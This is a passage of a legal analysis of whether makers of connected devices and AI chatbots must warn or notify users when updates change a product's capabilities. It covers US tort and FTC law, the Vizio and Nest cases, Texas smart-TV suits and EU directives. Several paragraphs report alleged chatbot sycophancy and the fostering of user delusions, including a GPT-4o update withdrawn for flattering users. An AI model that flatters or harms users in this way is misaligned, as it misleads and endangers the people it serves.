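Lewis and the ventilator insurer lost because the maker could not find the user. The Restatement calls the burden of warning people after a sale "daunting" and "invariably costly". In *Proximity-Driven Liability* (2014), the law professor Bryant Walker Smith argued that being unable to find users was becoming an outdated excuse. He pointed out that companies already know where customers are and what they buy, and can change the software on their computers several times a month. Courts may expect more of sellers that know more about their products and users and keep more control over them.

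His argument applies to all four conditions. A car that reports its own faults makes it easier for the manufacturer to learn of a risk, and harder for the manufacturer to claim that it could not have known. A subscription identifies the customer. If Lewis's snow blower had needed an account to start, Ariens would have known about him in 1982. A message on the product's screen cheaply reaches whoever is using it, even if that person bought it second-hand. Peck (2022), in *The Coming Connected-Products Liability Revolution*, makes the related point that a connected product never really leaves its maker's "remote but ever-present hands".

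The argument is convincing for the doorbell, but it has limits. An account identifies a customer, who may not be the person in danger. Some products go offline, and some people use chatbots without signing in. A company that supplies only a component may have no connection to the user. People may also not read the messages they receive, though that is more a question of evidence than of law.

If knowledge creates a duty, a company may prefer not to know. Smith recognised that a seller might avoid collecting or analysing data about how people use its products, sometimes for good reasons such as privacy. He suggested that courts could respond with "willful blindness", a criminal law doctrine that treats deliberately avoiding the truth as knowing it. Section 10 already partly addresses the problem by covering what a seller should have known.

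A company that can send a warning can usually also send a repair or withdraw the feature. For the doorbell's owner, removing the automatic unlocking would be far better than a message explaining its error rate. But American courts have been much less willing to require repairs or withdrawals than warnings. Lovick's trial judge told the jury that Wil-Rich had no duty to retrofit its old cultivators, and Lovick did not challenge the ruling. New York's highest court refused in 2010 to create a duty to recall or retrofit a lift truck. Michigan's highest court also refused to impose such a duty in 1995, but left open cases in which the manufacturer has taken on the duty or has a controlling relationship. A vendor that can rewrite a product overnight seems a good candidate for that exception.

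### The update as a new supply

Section 10 was designed for a maker that learns of a danger after selling the product, but the doorbell maker created the danger itself, two years after the sale. An injured visitor could therefore argue that the update was a new supply of software, with its own ordinary duty to warn. Smith suggested as much when he described over-the-air updates and subscriptions as arguably amounting to repeated sales. On that view, the relevant date for anything the update changed would be the day of the update, not the day of the original sale.

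This would help the visitor considerably. As the Iowa Supreme Court explained, a jury applying the ordinary test focuses on the danger and whether the maker could foresee it, and is not asked to consider how hard it would be to find the users. The visitor could also claim that the update was badly designed, which is a more natural complaint about a door that opens for strangers. The maker could not defend itself by proving that the original camera was safe.

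The date of the breach can also decide whether a claim is in time. Some states bar claims a fixed number of years after a product's sale or installation, however recent the injury. In the ventilator case, the trial judge used a ten-year limit to dismiss every claim except the one for failing to warn after the sale. The Minnesota Supreme Court then held that the limit did not apply to the ventilator, but in another case the later date could save such a claim. A similar argument worked for Lewis until his appeal. The consumer-protection statute he relied on did not exist when Ariens sold the snow blower, so he needed a later breach of duty.

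Section 2 gives the argument some support because it covers "distribution" as well as sale, and a free update is plausibly a distribution. One reply is that the customer bought a single product, which the maker maintains, and that treating every bug fix as a new product would discourage useful fixes. Another is that an update is only software, which may not be a product at all. The first reply is weaker when the update adds a major ability than when it corrects a fault. A judge could sensibly treat the automatic unlocking as a new supply and a security patch as maintenance.

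The argument doesn't cover every way a product can gain an ability. If a customer discovers a latent capability, nobody has supplied anything new, and only section 10 can require a warning. If an outside developer adds a tool to a chatbot's connector, the developer is the more obvious supplier, although the chatbot vendor may be the only company that can reach the user. When an agent writes and saves a tool, it is unclear whether anyone has distributed anything. The vendor's duty would then depend on whether it knew, or should have known, what its agents were saving.

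### Danger is the limit

All of these arguments depend on the product posing a danger. Section 10 covers a "substantial risk" of harm to people or property, and the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court said the duty does not extend to telling users about safety improvements. Ariens, for example, would not have had to notify its customers merely because a better snow blower had become available.

Tort law therefore requires no warning when a speaker gains a humidity sensor, and probably none when a camera starts recognising faces but does nothing else with them. A babysitter may strongly object to being on the camera's list of faces, and the owner might never have bought the camera had she known, but section 10 does not protect people from features they would simply rather not have. The duty can cover the loss of an ability, however. If an update stops a camera from detecting smoke, an owner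 who relies on it to do so is in danger.

### The objection about small makers

Lens argues that a duty that depends on the facts of each case will mostly apply to small manufacturers. Under such a duty, a manufacturer must warn if the danger justifies the cost of warning. A company with a thousand customers can write to them all cheaply and so would have to warn them, while a company with a million could cite the huge bill as a reason not to. She concludes that courts should not adopt this form of the duty.

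The difficulty with this argument is that the danger also grows with the number of products. Suppose that a letter costs $5 per customer and would prevent an average of $20 of harm. The small company spends $5,000 to prevent $20,000 of harm, and the large one spends $5 million to prevent $20 million. The warning is worth sending in both cases. A court would favour the large company only if it considered the total cost and ignored the harm prevented. Some courts may do so, and the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court partly excused Ariens because there were too many potential users to identify. But Deere, despite its size, looked for the owners of its cultivators more than a decade before Wil-Rich did.

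For connected products, the balance may shift differently. An app message costs about the same to write whether it goes to a thousand people or a million. Finding out what has changed is the expensive part, and a small vendor has to run as many test problems as a large one to detect a five-point improvement. Small vendors do face a burden, but it comes from testing and monitoring, which Lens's argument about the cost of notices does not cover.

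### Whether software is a product

All of this assumes that a product caused the harm. Section 19 of the Restatement defines a product as tangible property that a business distributes for use or consumption. It also counts other things, such as electricity, when people buy and use them in a similar enough way, but it excludes services. A doorbell camera plainly qualifies, and the software inside it is easy to treat as part of the device. A chatbot on a website is harder to classify because it has no physical form, runs on the vendor's computers, and produces mostly words.

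The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) points out that contract law governed almost all disputes about software for nearly fifty years. That suited vendors, who write the contracts. Their strongest argument against change is that a chatbot's answers are speech. Courts have generally refused to treat the ideas in a book as a defective product, and these answers look more like the contents of a book than the blades of a snow blower. Vendors can also argue that a service they adjust every week is closer to advice than to goods.

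By contrast, Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, regards product liability as one of the most promising ways to deal with harm from AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) presents the existing rules as sufficient when someone can trace an accident to bad design, bad programming or poor instructions. The case for relying on product liability is strongest when the harm comes from how the system works. A broken age check or spending limit is a design fault whether or not the system also produces speech.

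Judges have started to make the same distinction. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of the case. She held that the app was a product where the claims concerned defects in the app itself rather than the ideas or expressions in it. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

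Some accounts overstate what that ruling established. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim. Nobody had yet proved that the app was defective or that it caused the death. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided either question. A trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, although other plaintiffs can cite it.

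In *Nazario v. ByteDance*, a New York trial court also allowed product-liability claims about an algorithm's design to proceed. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) cites the case as a sign of where the law may be going. Hollingsworth LLP's *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (2026) reports that some jurisdictions are beginning to consider AI platforms as products. The law is moving in plaintiffs' favor, but far from uniformly. The European Union's new strict-liability rules expressly cover software, while the United States has no general statute that settles the question.

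Ordinary negligence law requires people and companies to take reasonable care even when no product is involved, so a plaintiff who cannot establish that a chatbot is a product can still argue that the vendor carelessly failed to warn her. She would first have to persuade a court that the vendor owed her a duty, which is easier under product law.

### What the chatbot suits allege

Most of the suits against AI companies concern the product's original design. In *Garcia*, the mother sued over how Character Technologies had built the app and over its failure to warn. Changes to the app after her son started using it were not central to her case. The state suits are similar. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and its ten counts include negligence and strict liability for failure to warn, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. Strict liability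 means the plaintiff need not prove carelessness, though in warning cases many courts now apply much the same test to strict liability and negligence claims.

Eight more states sued OpenAI in October. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states accuse the company of designing ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and of failing to disclose known risks. Neither that report nor *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) mentions a claim that an update made ChatGPT dangerous and that users were not warned. Some of the states also want courts to restrict self-improving models until a developer can show that the models are aligned with human values. That restriction would limit future products but would not require OpenAI to disclose past changes.

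Two private cases bear more closely on capability changes. Allan Brooks, a Canadian, alleges that ChatGPT drew him into delusions although he had no history of mental illness. His original complaint, from November 2025, described ChatGPT as a "resource tool" that had worked for him for more than two years and then changed without warning. His amended complaint (Tech Justice Law, 2025) also alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be addictive and sycophantic and released it without any warning. Jacob Irwin makes the same design claim in a separate complaint (Tech Justice Law, 2025).

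The difference affects what each man has to prove. If ChatGPT was dangerous from the start, the ordinary duty applies and nobody needs to identify a particular update. If it became dangerous later, Brooks would have to show which change made it dangerous and what OpenAI knew at the time. To show this, he would need OpenAI's internal records, since outsiders rarely have the old version to compare.

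The other case is *Raine v. OpenAI*, which the parents of a 16-year-old boy filed in California in August 2025 after he died by suicide. Their amended complaint, filed that October, alleges that OpenAI loosened its instructions for conversations about suicide in February 2025, when their son was already using ChatGPT. OpenAI denies responsibility and argues that he misused the product. The alleged change altered what OpenAI's instructions allowed the model to do with a capability it already had. Section 10 does not distinguish such a change from a new capability, because its test is only whether the product poses a danger.

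OpenAI has acknowledged one update of roughly this kind. On 25 April 2025, it released a version of GPT-4o that flattered and agreed with users so readily that the company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI later said that it had not announced the change in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and that some of its expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Those admissions don't prove that the update injured anybody, but a plaintiff would want such evidence to show what the company should have known. The quick withdrawal also suggests that a large vendor can act on a danger within days once it has decided that one exists.

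Congress could settle whether AI is a product, a question that has taken up much of the argument in the chatbot cases. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and allow people to sue their developers under federal law, including for failure to warn. A user would still have to prove that an update harmed her, and the bill would not give her a new warning claim if she merely disliked her camera's new ability.

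## Regulators and features that buyers were not told about

Tort law offers no remedy to an owner who merely dislikes what her doorbell camera can now do, but consumer-protection law might, because it protects people's choices as well as their safety. The main federal rule is section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Only the FTC can enforce it, so the owner could not sue under it. But every state has its own consumer-protection statute, and state attorneys general brought the most recent cases about televisions.

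### When silence counts as deception

The FTC (1983) set out its test for deception in a letter to Congress. A company must have said, omitted or done something that is likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably. Selling "Danish pastry" is not deceptive just because a few customers think it comes from Denmark. The misleading point must also be material, meaning that it is likely to affect a consumer's choice of a product or conduct regarding it. The FTC does not have to prove that anyone was actually misled or that the company intended to mislead.

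The part about conduct lets the test reach products that change after sale. The doorbell's owner has already paid, so a later omission cannot affect her decision to buy, but it can still affect whether she turns off the face matching or what she tells the babysitter. The FTC's letter cites a complaint against Volkswagen over inaccurate instructions for replacing an oil filter, which a driver needs only once she has the car. Another complaint charged Ford with hiding an engine defect from existing owners as well as buyers.

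The FTC presumes that some facts are material, including those about a product's safety, cost and central characteristics. For other facts, it may need evidence, such as a survey or a higher price for products with the feature. Face recognition in a doorbell camera would probably count as a central characteristic, but the FTC might well need such evidence for a humidity sensor in a speaker.

The FTC's fullest account of nondisclosure comes from *In the Matter of International Harvester Company* (1984). Harvester had made about 1.3 million petrol tractors with the fuel tank between the driver and the engine. If the fuel cap came off while the tractor was hot, petrol could shoot out and catch fire. At least one person died and eleven others suffered burns. The company knew of the danger but did not warn owners properly until 1980.

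In its decision, the FTC described two ways silence can deceive. The first is telling half the truth. Advertisements for the tonic Geritol claimed that it reduced tiredness but did not say that most tired people do not lack the vitamins and iron it contains. The second is staying silent when buyers will assume something false. Buyers assume that any car can reach 55 miles per hour, so a maker whose car could reach only 35 would have to tell them.

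Any other silence is a "pure omission", where the seller has said nothing about a subject and the circumstances give its silence no meaning. The FTC does not treat pure omissions as deceptive, because there is no limit to what customers might wrongly believe. A customer may want to know the salt content of canned beans, or the canner's policy on trade with Chile, and no advertisement could cover every such subject. Harvester's silence was a pure omission. Fewer than 0.001% of its tractors had injured anyone in this way, so its implied claim that they were reasonably fit for use was true.

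A pure omission can still be unfair if the FTC shows that it caused substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that no benefit to consumers or competition outweighs. Congress later wrote this test into the FTC Act. Harvester's omission was unfair under this test because the burns were severe and the warning campaign the company eventually ran cost roughly $4.40 per customer, or about $2.8 million for some 630,000 customers. The FTC issued no order because Harvester had stopped making these tractors and its campaign had already done what an order could do.

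This distinction can make it harder for the FTC to act against a company that says nothing about a software update than against one that partly describes it. If the doorbell maker adds face matching and says nothing, it has arguably made a pure omission, and the FTC must prove an injury. If it sends a note about "smarter alerts", it has told a half-truth, and the FTC can use the easier test for deception. A maker that sends no note may also be telling a half-truth if its website still says the camera only detects movement. European law on unfair commercial practices has its own rule against misleading omissions.

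### Vizio's televisions

The FTC applied these tests to an update in 2017, when it and the state of New Jersey sued the television maker Vizio. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable and Monetary Relief* (2017) describes automated content recognition (ACR) software that captured some of the pixels on the screen, second by second, and sent them to Vizio's servers. The servers matched them against a database of programmes, films and advertisements. The software captured content from DVDs and cable boxes as well as streaming devices.

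Vizio began building ACR into new televisions in February 2014. It also installed the software remotely on televisions that people had already bought without it. Vizio then displayed a message on those sets stating that the privacy policy had changed, that "Smart Interactivity has been enabled on your TV", and that owners could disable it in the settings menu. The message did not mention viewing data and vanished after one minute.

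An owner who was out of the room would have missed the on-screen message. One who read it and went to the settings would have found only the description "Enables program offers and suggestions". People who bought new sets from August 2014 saw no on-screen message about the collection.

Vizio passed the viewing records to other companies, which used them to measure audiences, to check whether advertisements worked and eventually to aim advertisements at people's other devices. A data firm matched the televisions' internet addresses to households and added details such as age, income and marital status. Vizio's contracts forbade these companies to identify anyone by name. In March 2016, during the investigation, Vizio sent a second message, which mentioned viewing data for the first time and disappeared after 30 seconds.

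The complaint has three counts, each under both federal and New Jersey law.

| Count | Charge | Main facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unfair tracking | Vizio collected detailed viewing data in people's homes and shared it without their consent |
| 2 | Deceptive omission | Vizio described Smart Interactivity as a source of programme suggestions and did not adequately disclose the tracking |
| 3 | Deceptive statement | Vizio promised suggestions, but most sets had received none for more than two years |

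The second count concerns a half-truth like Geritol's. Vizio had named and described the feature, so it could hardly argue that it had made no claim about it. The third count concerns an ordinary false promise and would stand even if the televisions had collected nothing. If Vizio had installed the software without a message or description, the FTC would have had to rely mainly on the first count, which is the hardest to prove.

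None of the FTC's counts against Vizio alleges that adding software to a television after the sale is wrong in itself. The remote installation appears among the facts, but the counts cover both new and old sets. If Vizio had used the same update to add a game, with an equally vague message, the FTC would have had very little to sue over.

All three commissioners voted for the case, but Ohlhausen (2017) had doubts about the first count. In *Concurring Statement of Acting Chairman Maureen K. Ohlhausen*, she pointed out that the FTC had never before alleged that a household's viewing was sensitive information, as health and financial records are. Congress had protected some viewing records in other statutes, but the FTC Act does not let the agency find a practice unfair mainly on grounds of public policy. The Act requires a substantial injury, and she thought the agency should examine more rigorously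 what that means for personal data.

She did support the count on deceptive omission. Evidence showed that people don't expect a television to report what they watch, and those who knew might choose a different television or change the settings. People whose televisions gained the software after purchase can only change the settings, but that choice is enough to make the omission material.

Her doubt about injury applies more strongly to most new AI functions than to Vizio's tracking. A regulator would struggle to show, for example, that a family was substantially injured because its speaker can now hold a longer conversation.

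### What Vizio agreed to

Vizio settled for $2.2 million. According to the FTC, that was $1.5 million for the agency and $1 million for New Jersey, with $300,000 of the state's share suspended. The total is about 20 cents for each of the 11 million televisions, a weak deterrent for a company that was selling the data.

The FTC would find it harder today to get even the money it got from Vizio. It sued Vizio under section 13(b) of the FTC Act, and in 2021 the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that this section does not allow courts to award money. States can still seek penalties under their own statutes. New Jersey's share of the Vizio settlement included $915,940 in civil penalties.

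The terms on disclosure are more demanding than the payment. Under the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2017), Vizio must do the following before it collects any viewing data:

- It must tell the consumer what kinds of data it will collect, use and share, what kinds of companies will receive them, and why it shares them.
- It must do so prominently and separately from any privacy policy or terms of use. In a firmware update, the disclosure must be "unavoidable".
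- It must get the consumer's express consent, and get it again if any of those terms changes materially.
- It must explain how to withdraw consent.

Vizio also had to delete most of the data it had collected before March 2016, run a privacy programme and pay for outside assessments of it every two years for 20 years.

A pop-up that disappears by itself could not satisfy these terms, because Vizio needs an answer before it can start collecting viewing data. The repeat consent requirement comes closest to a general duty to disclose capability changes. The order defines viewing data to include anything derived from it. If Vizio trained a model to guess from a household's programmes that somebody there was ill, it would probably need fresh consent even though the television collected nothing new, because it would be using a kind of data that it had not disclosed.

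The order does not cover features unrelated to data. For example, Vizio would not need anyone's permission to add a voice that reads the news, as long as the company collected no viewing data through it and did not misstate how it handled customers' information.

The order binds only Vizio, which neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Because the case settled, no court ruled on whether a vague pop-up is a deceptive omission or whether tracking what a family watches is a substantial injury. Other makers can use the order as a guide to what the FTC wanted in 2017. In a post, the FTC advised businesses to get consent before collecting sensitive information that customers would not expect them to collect.

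### The microphone in Nest Secure

Vizio's older televisions had no tracking software when people bought them, but Google's Nest Secure home alarm was sold with a microphone that was missing from the published specifications. Owners learned about the microphone in February 2019, when Google announced that the alarm's keypad could now run its voice assistant.

In most respects Google handled the new feature much better than Vizio had. It planned to email owners instructions for turning on the assistant when it became available to them. The microphone was off by default, and the assistant would not work until the owner enabled it in the app. Google also said plainly in its announcement that the keypad had a microphone.

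Google failed to tell buyers about the Nest Secure's microphone when it sold them the device. Meyer (2019) reports in *Google Admits ‘Error’ After It Forgot to Tell Nest Secure Users* that Google called the omission "an error on our part" and said it had never meant to keep the microphone secret. Google had installed the microphone to support later features, such as detecting breaking glass, and said it had never been on.

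That last point is a good defence to a charge of unfairness, since a microphone that has never recorded anyone has probably not injured anyone, but it is a weaker defence to a charge of deception. A buyer may reasonably assume that a device's parts list is complete, and some people would choose another alarm to avoid having a microphone in the hallway. Google's explanation doesn't help much against a charge of deception either. A maker that installs hardware for features it has yet to build knows at the time of sale that the product may gain an ability, and it could list the part in one line of text.

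Three Republican senators on the Commerce Committee wrote to Google later that month to ask about the microphone. No FTC case appears to have followed, so nobody has tested either argument. Buyers who had relied on the specifications got an apology and could leave the assistant off.

### Texas and the television makers

Other companies kept using ACR after Vizio's settlement. Bloomberg Law's *Samsung, Sony, LG, Chinese Companies Sued in Texas Privacy Cases* (2025) reports that Texas attorney general Ken Paxton sued Sony, Samsung, LG, Hisense and TCL on 15 December 2025. He accused them of recording what people watched without their consent and selling the information.

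These suits concern disclosure and consent generally, and only partly features added after sale. According to SlashGear's *Texas Sues Major Smart TV Companies Over Spying Software Claims*, the state alleges that the makers either turned ACR on by default or used confusing setup screens and dense disclosures to steer people into accepting it. Most of that happens when an owner first plugs the television in. A Vizio owner whose television received the new software two years later never saw a setup screen for it.

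The suits address what a buyer can fairly expect, which also matters for later changes. IAPP's *Automated content recognition technology takes privacy enforcement spotlight* quotes a privacy lawyer, Andrew Folks, who says people may expect a streaming service to record what they watch in its own app, but may not expect the television's maker to record what they play on a DVD player. Folks adds that makers have long bundled consent into setup. If the request for viewing data is among the steps needed to make the television work, a tired owner will agree to all of it.

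Texas had little early success in its lawsuits over data collection by smart TVs. Bloomberg Law's *LG, TCL Get Early Wins in Paxton’s Illegal TV Spying Litigation* (2025) reports that judges refused on 19 December to order LG and TCL to stop collecting data while the cases went on. Texas dropped its claims against LG four days later, according to Bloomberg Law's *LG Defeats Texas TV Spying Claims After Paxton Withdraws* (2025). The state obtained temporary orders against Hisense and Samsung, but the court set aside the Samsung order of 5 January 2026 after one day, according to CyberInsider's *Samsung to update smart TV data practices following Texas lawsuit*.

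Samsung settled with Texas in February 2026, agreeing to stop collecting ACR data without informed consent and to add clear and conspicuous consent screens, according to Bloomberg Law's *Samsung Updates Privacy Notice to End Paxton TV Spying Lawsuit* (2026). Fox 26 Houston's *Samsung updates TV data consent settings after Texas sues over 'spying'* reports that the agreement does not ban the software. KSST Radio's *Attorney General Paxton Secures Privacy Agreement With LG* (2026) reported a similar deal with LG on 12 May, even though Texas had dropped claims in December.

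The LG terms reported in Fox 26 Houston's *LG to alert smart TV users of data collection* combine two designs. LG may not gather viewing data without informed consent, which suggests that collection doesn't start until the owner agrees. But its new pop-up must also give her a clear way to opt out, as Vizio's first message did, which suggests that collection continues until she objects. The difference matters a great deal for an owner who ignores the screen.

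Samsung and LG have to update televisions that people already own to deliver the new screens asking permission for tracking. They are now doing this remotely, as Vizio did when it added tracking to sets in people's homes. Aaron Alva, a former FTC technologist, told IAPP that makers can also typically identify sets in Texas by their internet addresses and turn off collection there from their own servers.

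Texas relied on its Deceptive Trade Practices Act, which bans deceptive conduct towards consumers. Folks told IAPP that statutes of this kind give states a clearer path and broader remedies than general privacy laws do. Texas has used the act in privacy cases that ended in settlements of $1.4 billion with Meta and $1.375 billion with Google. The Meta case was about face recognition that Facebook had switched on for its users' photographs, and the settlement was more than 600 times what Vizio paid.

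Other states are following. Nebraska sued TCL on 25 November 2026, according to the announcement in KVSH's *Attorney General Hilgers Files Suit Against TCL For Illegally Spying On Nebraskans* (2026). The state alleges, but has not yet proved, that TCL's televisions capture sound and pictures every half second from anything connected to them, and that a set taken offline saves the information and sends it once it reconnects. Mike Hilgers, the attorney general, argues that most Nebraskans would not have bought a TCL set if they had truly understood ACR and the company's links to the Chinese government. This is an argument that the information was material to the decision to buy.

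Owners who sue for themselves have had less success. A federal judge in California dismissed most of a proposed class action over Sony's collection of viewing data from smart TVs, according to Law360's *Sony Must Face Trimmed Suit Over Smart TV Data Collection*. The judge found that the plaintiffs had not adequately pleaded more than a dozen wiretap and privacy claims, but allowed two common-law claims to proceed.

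### AI functions on devices already in the home

Owners have also objected to AI features they had not asked for. In December 2025, some owners of LG televisions found that an update had added a shortcut to Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, that they could not delete. After an outcry, LG said it would let them remove it. Because the shortcut was visible, the dispute was more about owners' lack of choice than about secrecy.

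Software can also spread from one device to another. Bode, in *smart tv*, relays a report that since at least 2024 some LG monitors had installed an app through Windows Update on the computers connected to them, and had put pop-up advertisements for McAfee's security software on those computers. This was not an AI function, but one could arrive in the same way. Someone who buys a monitor has even less reason than a television owner to expect it to change what her computer does.

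The suit over Ring's Familiar Faces is about the consent of the people whose faces the cameras scan, so even an excellent notice to Ring's customers would not address its claim. Some states require such consent by statute. In its 2019 announcement about Nest Secure, Google noted that face alerts on its own doorbell did not work in Illinois, which has a strict law on biometric data. That law protected visitors such as babysitters better than a duty to inform the owner would have, because it kept the feature from being used in the state.

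The FTC has come closest to this subject in a February 2024 warning, in which its staff wrote that a company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it loosens its data practices, for example by starting to use customers' data to train AI, and tells them only through a quiet, retroactive change to its terms. The warning would cover a doorbell maker that began to train a face-matching model on old recordings after promising not to, but not one that added a new function without changing its data practices. A staff warning is not binding, although companies can see from it where the agency might bring a case.

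### Why data collection draws the cases

The Vizio, Samsung and LG settlements all concern data about what people watch. The Nest Secure controversy was about a microphone, and the Ring suit is about faces. Regulators and plaintiffs have mostly targeted a device's ability to sense and record, for practical reasons. An owner would notice a new assistant within a day, but she can't discover ACR by using her television, because the picture looks the same with it on or off. A company that sells data also leaves contracts and payments that investigators can find.

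The remedy is also simple, since a court or regulator can tell a company to ask before it collects data. What an order should require is less obvious when a chatbot becomes more persuasive, because the vendor may not know how much the chatbot has changed, and the customer may have no setting that restores the old version.

Section 5 is broader than this pattern of cases. The tractor decision did not involve data, and its reasoning fits some AI products fairly well. If a read-only connector gains a tool for deleting a customer's files, it could cause her a substantial loss that she had no reason to guard against, and telling her about the tool would cost the developer very little. If the connector's listing still described it as read-only, the listing would be false, so the FTC would not need to prove the loss.

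The theory is much weaker for an ability that is neither dangerous nor contrary to anything the company has said. For example, parents may be dismayed when a homework assistant they pay for starts writing whole essays. If the vendor advertised "help with homework", they could argue that the phrase implied a tutor, not a ghostwriter, and a survey of other parents might support them. If the vendor made no specific claim, the parents could point only to a pure omission, and a regulator would find their injury hard to measure.

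## European law on modified and learning products

American law offers little to parents whose homework assistant starts writing whole essays, but European contract law may help them. The main rule is Article 19 of *Directive (EU) 2019/770 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019). A directive is an EU law that each member state must write into its national law, so a customer in Lisbon relies on the Portuguese version.

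### Changes to a continuing service

Article 19 applies when a trader supplies digital content or a digital service over a period of time, such as a subscription to a chatbot. Its conditions do not cover changes that merely keep the service "in conformity", meaning as good as the contract and the law require. For any change beyond that, the trader has to meet these conditions:

- The contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it.
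- The consumer pays nothing extra.
- The trader tells the consumer about the change clearly and comprehensibly.
- If the change harms the consumer's access to the service or use of it, and the harm is more than minor, the trader also sends a notice reasonably in advance, in a form she can keep, such as an email. It describes the change, its date and her right to end the contract or keep the old version.

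The third condition is the closest thing in European consumer law to a general duty to disclose new capabilities. It applies whether or not the product is dangerous or its advertising misleading, and it covers improvements as well as losses. A vendor that gives its subscription chatbot the ability to place orders has to tell subscribers, even if they would all welcome the change. But Article 19 sets no date or minimum detail for this simpler notice, so a vendor could argue that one clear line in the app is enough.

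After a harmful change, the consumer can end the contract free of charge within 30 days of the notice or the change, whichever is later. If the vendor makes the change on 1 April but gives notice only on 1 June, the consumer has until 1 July. If the vendor never gives notice, the 30 days arguably never start. The consumer loses this right if the vendor lets them keep the old version at no extra cost and that version still conforms to the contract. A vendor that replaces an AI model could therefore avoid cancellations by keeping the old model available on those terms.

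A new ability can also be harmful in this sense. The parents could argue that an assistant that writes essays on request has become a worse tutor. If they were right, they would be entitled to advance notice and could cancel the contract. The vendor would reply that the harm is minor because the child can still ask for hints. A setting that turns off essay writing would probably remove the parents' right to cancel, but not the vendor's duty to tell them about the change.

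Article 19 fits some kinds of capability change better than others. Replacing the model behind a chatbot is a modification by the trader if it goes beyond upkeep. The directive also covers many services for which consumers provide personal data instead of paying money. In May 2025, Google changed Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its consumer app gave no sign of the change. An update like that would be hard to reconcile with Article 19 if it went beyond upkeep and users did not hear about it in some other way. The article does not easily cover latent capabilities or tools that outside developers add, because the vendor has not made the change. The American argument that an update is a new supply has the same limit. An agent that saves its own tool is a harder case, because the vendor designed it to make such changes.

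### Software that comes with goods

The hypothetical doorbell camera probably falls outside Article 19, because Article 3(4) of the same directive excludes software that is built into or connected to goods and supplied with them under the sales contract. If it is unclear whether the software was part of the sale, it is presumed to have been.

Directive 2019/771 covers the sale of goods. It requires the seller to tell buyers about the updates that keep the goods in conformity, including security updates, and to make sure that buyers get them. It has no counterpart to Article 19, so it sets no conditions for updates that add features beyond what conformity requires.

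Oddly, the duty to announce the same capability can therefore depend on how the customer pays for it. If face matching arrives in software included in the camera's price, the maker has no specific duty under either directive to announce it. If it comes with a separate monthly subscription, as Ring's Familiar Faces does, Article 19 can apply and the company has to tell the subscriber.

The owner could still argue that the updated camera no longer conforms to the sales contract, since sellers can be liable for later faults in a product's digital elements. That argument works well if an update makes the picture worse, but it is much weaker if the camera still does everything promised on the box and has gained a new function. She would also have to bring the claim against the seller, which may be a shop that knows nothing about the update.

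### Losses and gains

*Directive (EU) 2024/825 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) adds to the EU's list of commercial practices that are unfair in all circumstances. One new entry bans withholding the fact that a software update will impair a product. Another bans presenting an update as necessary when it only enhances features. Member states have had to apply these rules, which cover goods as well as services, since 27 September 2026.

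The recitals, the numbered explanations before a directive's articles, give the example of a smartphone. A trader who invites people to update the phone's operating system must not hide that the update will drain the battery, make some apps work worse or slow the whole phone. This applies to security updates too. The developer of an update is expected to know about such effects, while a shop can rely on reliable information from the developer or a public authority. The ban on hiding these effects has no exception for minor harm, unlike the right to cancel under Article 19.

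No entry on the list bans failing to disclose a capability gained after purchase. An authority would have to use the general rule on misleading omissions. It would have to show that the trader left out information the average consumer needs to make an informed decision, and that the omission was likely to change that decision. The decision can come after the purchase, such as whether to keep the product. This test is close to the American test of whether an omission is material.

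| Rule | The update takes something away | The update adds something |
|---|---|---|
| Article 19, for continuing services | Clear notice, plus advance notice and usually a right to cancel if the harm is more than minor | Clear notice, with no set date |
| Directive 2019/771, for software sold with goods | A claim against the seller if the goods no longer conform | No specific duty to announce it |
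| Unfair-practices law, for both | Withholding the fact is always unfair | Silence is unfair only if it is likely to affect a consumer's decision |

Suppose that face matching drains the camera's battery faster. The maker has to tell the owner about the battery drain, but the ban does not require it to disclose the face matching, which most owners would probably consider more important.

There are understandable reasons for treating losses and gains differently. Directive 2024/825 is part of the EU's environmental policy, and these entries are meant to stop companies from making working devices obsolete early. A loss is also easier to define, because the buyer had something and no longer has it. A ban on silence about every gain would cover trivial additions such as new emoji, and important notices would be harder to find among the rest. Lawmakers could avoid that problem by requiring notice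 only for certain gains, such as the ability to record people, spend money or act without asking. Data-protection law already requires some notice of this kind, because a company that wants to use personal data for a new purpose generally has to first tell the people concerned, who could include the babysitter as well as the owner.

The ban on calling feature updates necessary gives owners some protection against unwanted new capabilities. A camera maker may not describe an update as necessary if it just adds face matching. But the ban covers updates that "only" enhance features, so a maker could combine face matching with a security patch and arguably call the whole package necessary. The owner would then have to accept face matching to keep her camera secure. Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, is due to require makers to supply security updates separately from feature updates where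 technically feasible.

### Liability for defective software

These contract and consumer rules protect people's choices. If a changed product injures someone, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) applies. It replaces a 1985 product-liability directive and requires manufacturers to pay for damage caused by a defective product even if nobody can show that they were careless.

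The new rules cover products that first go on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text had 9 December, which many summaries still repeat, but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date in May. Under the original wording, neither law would have covered a product launched on 9 December, because the 1985 directive continues to apply only to products placed on the market before that day.

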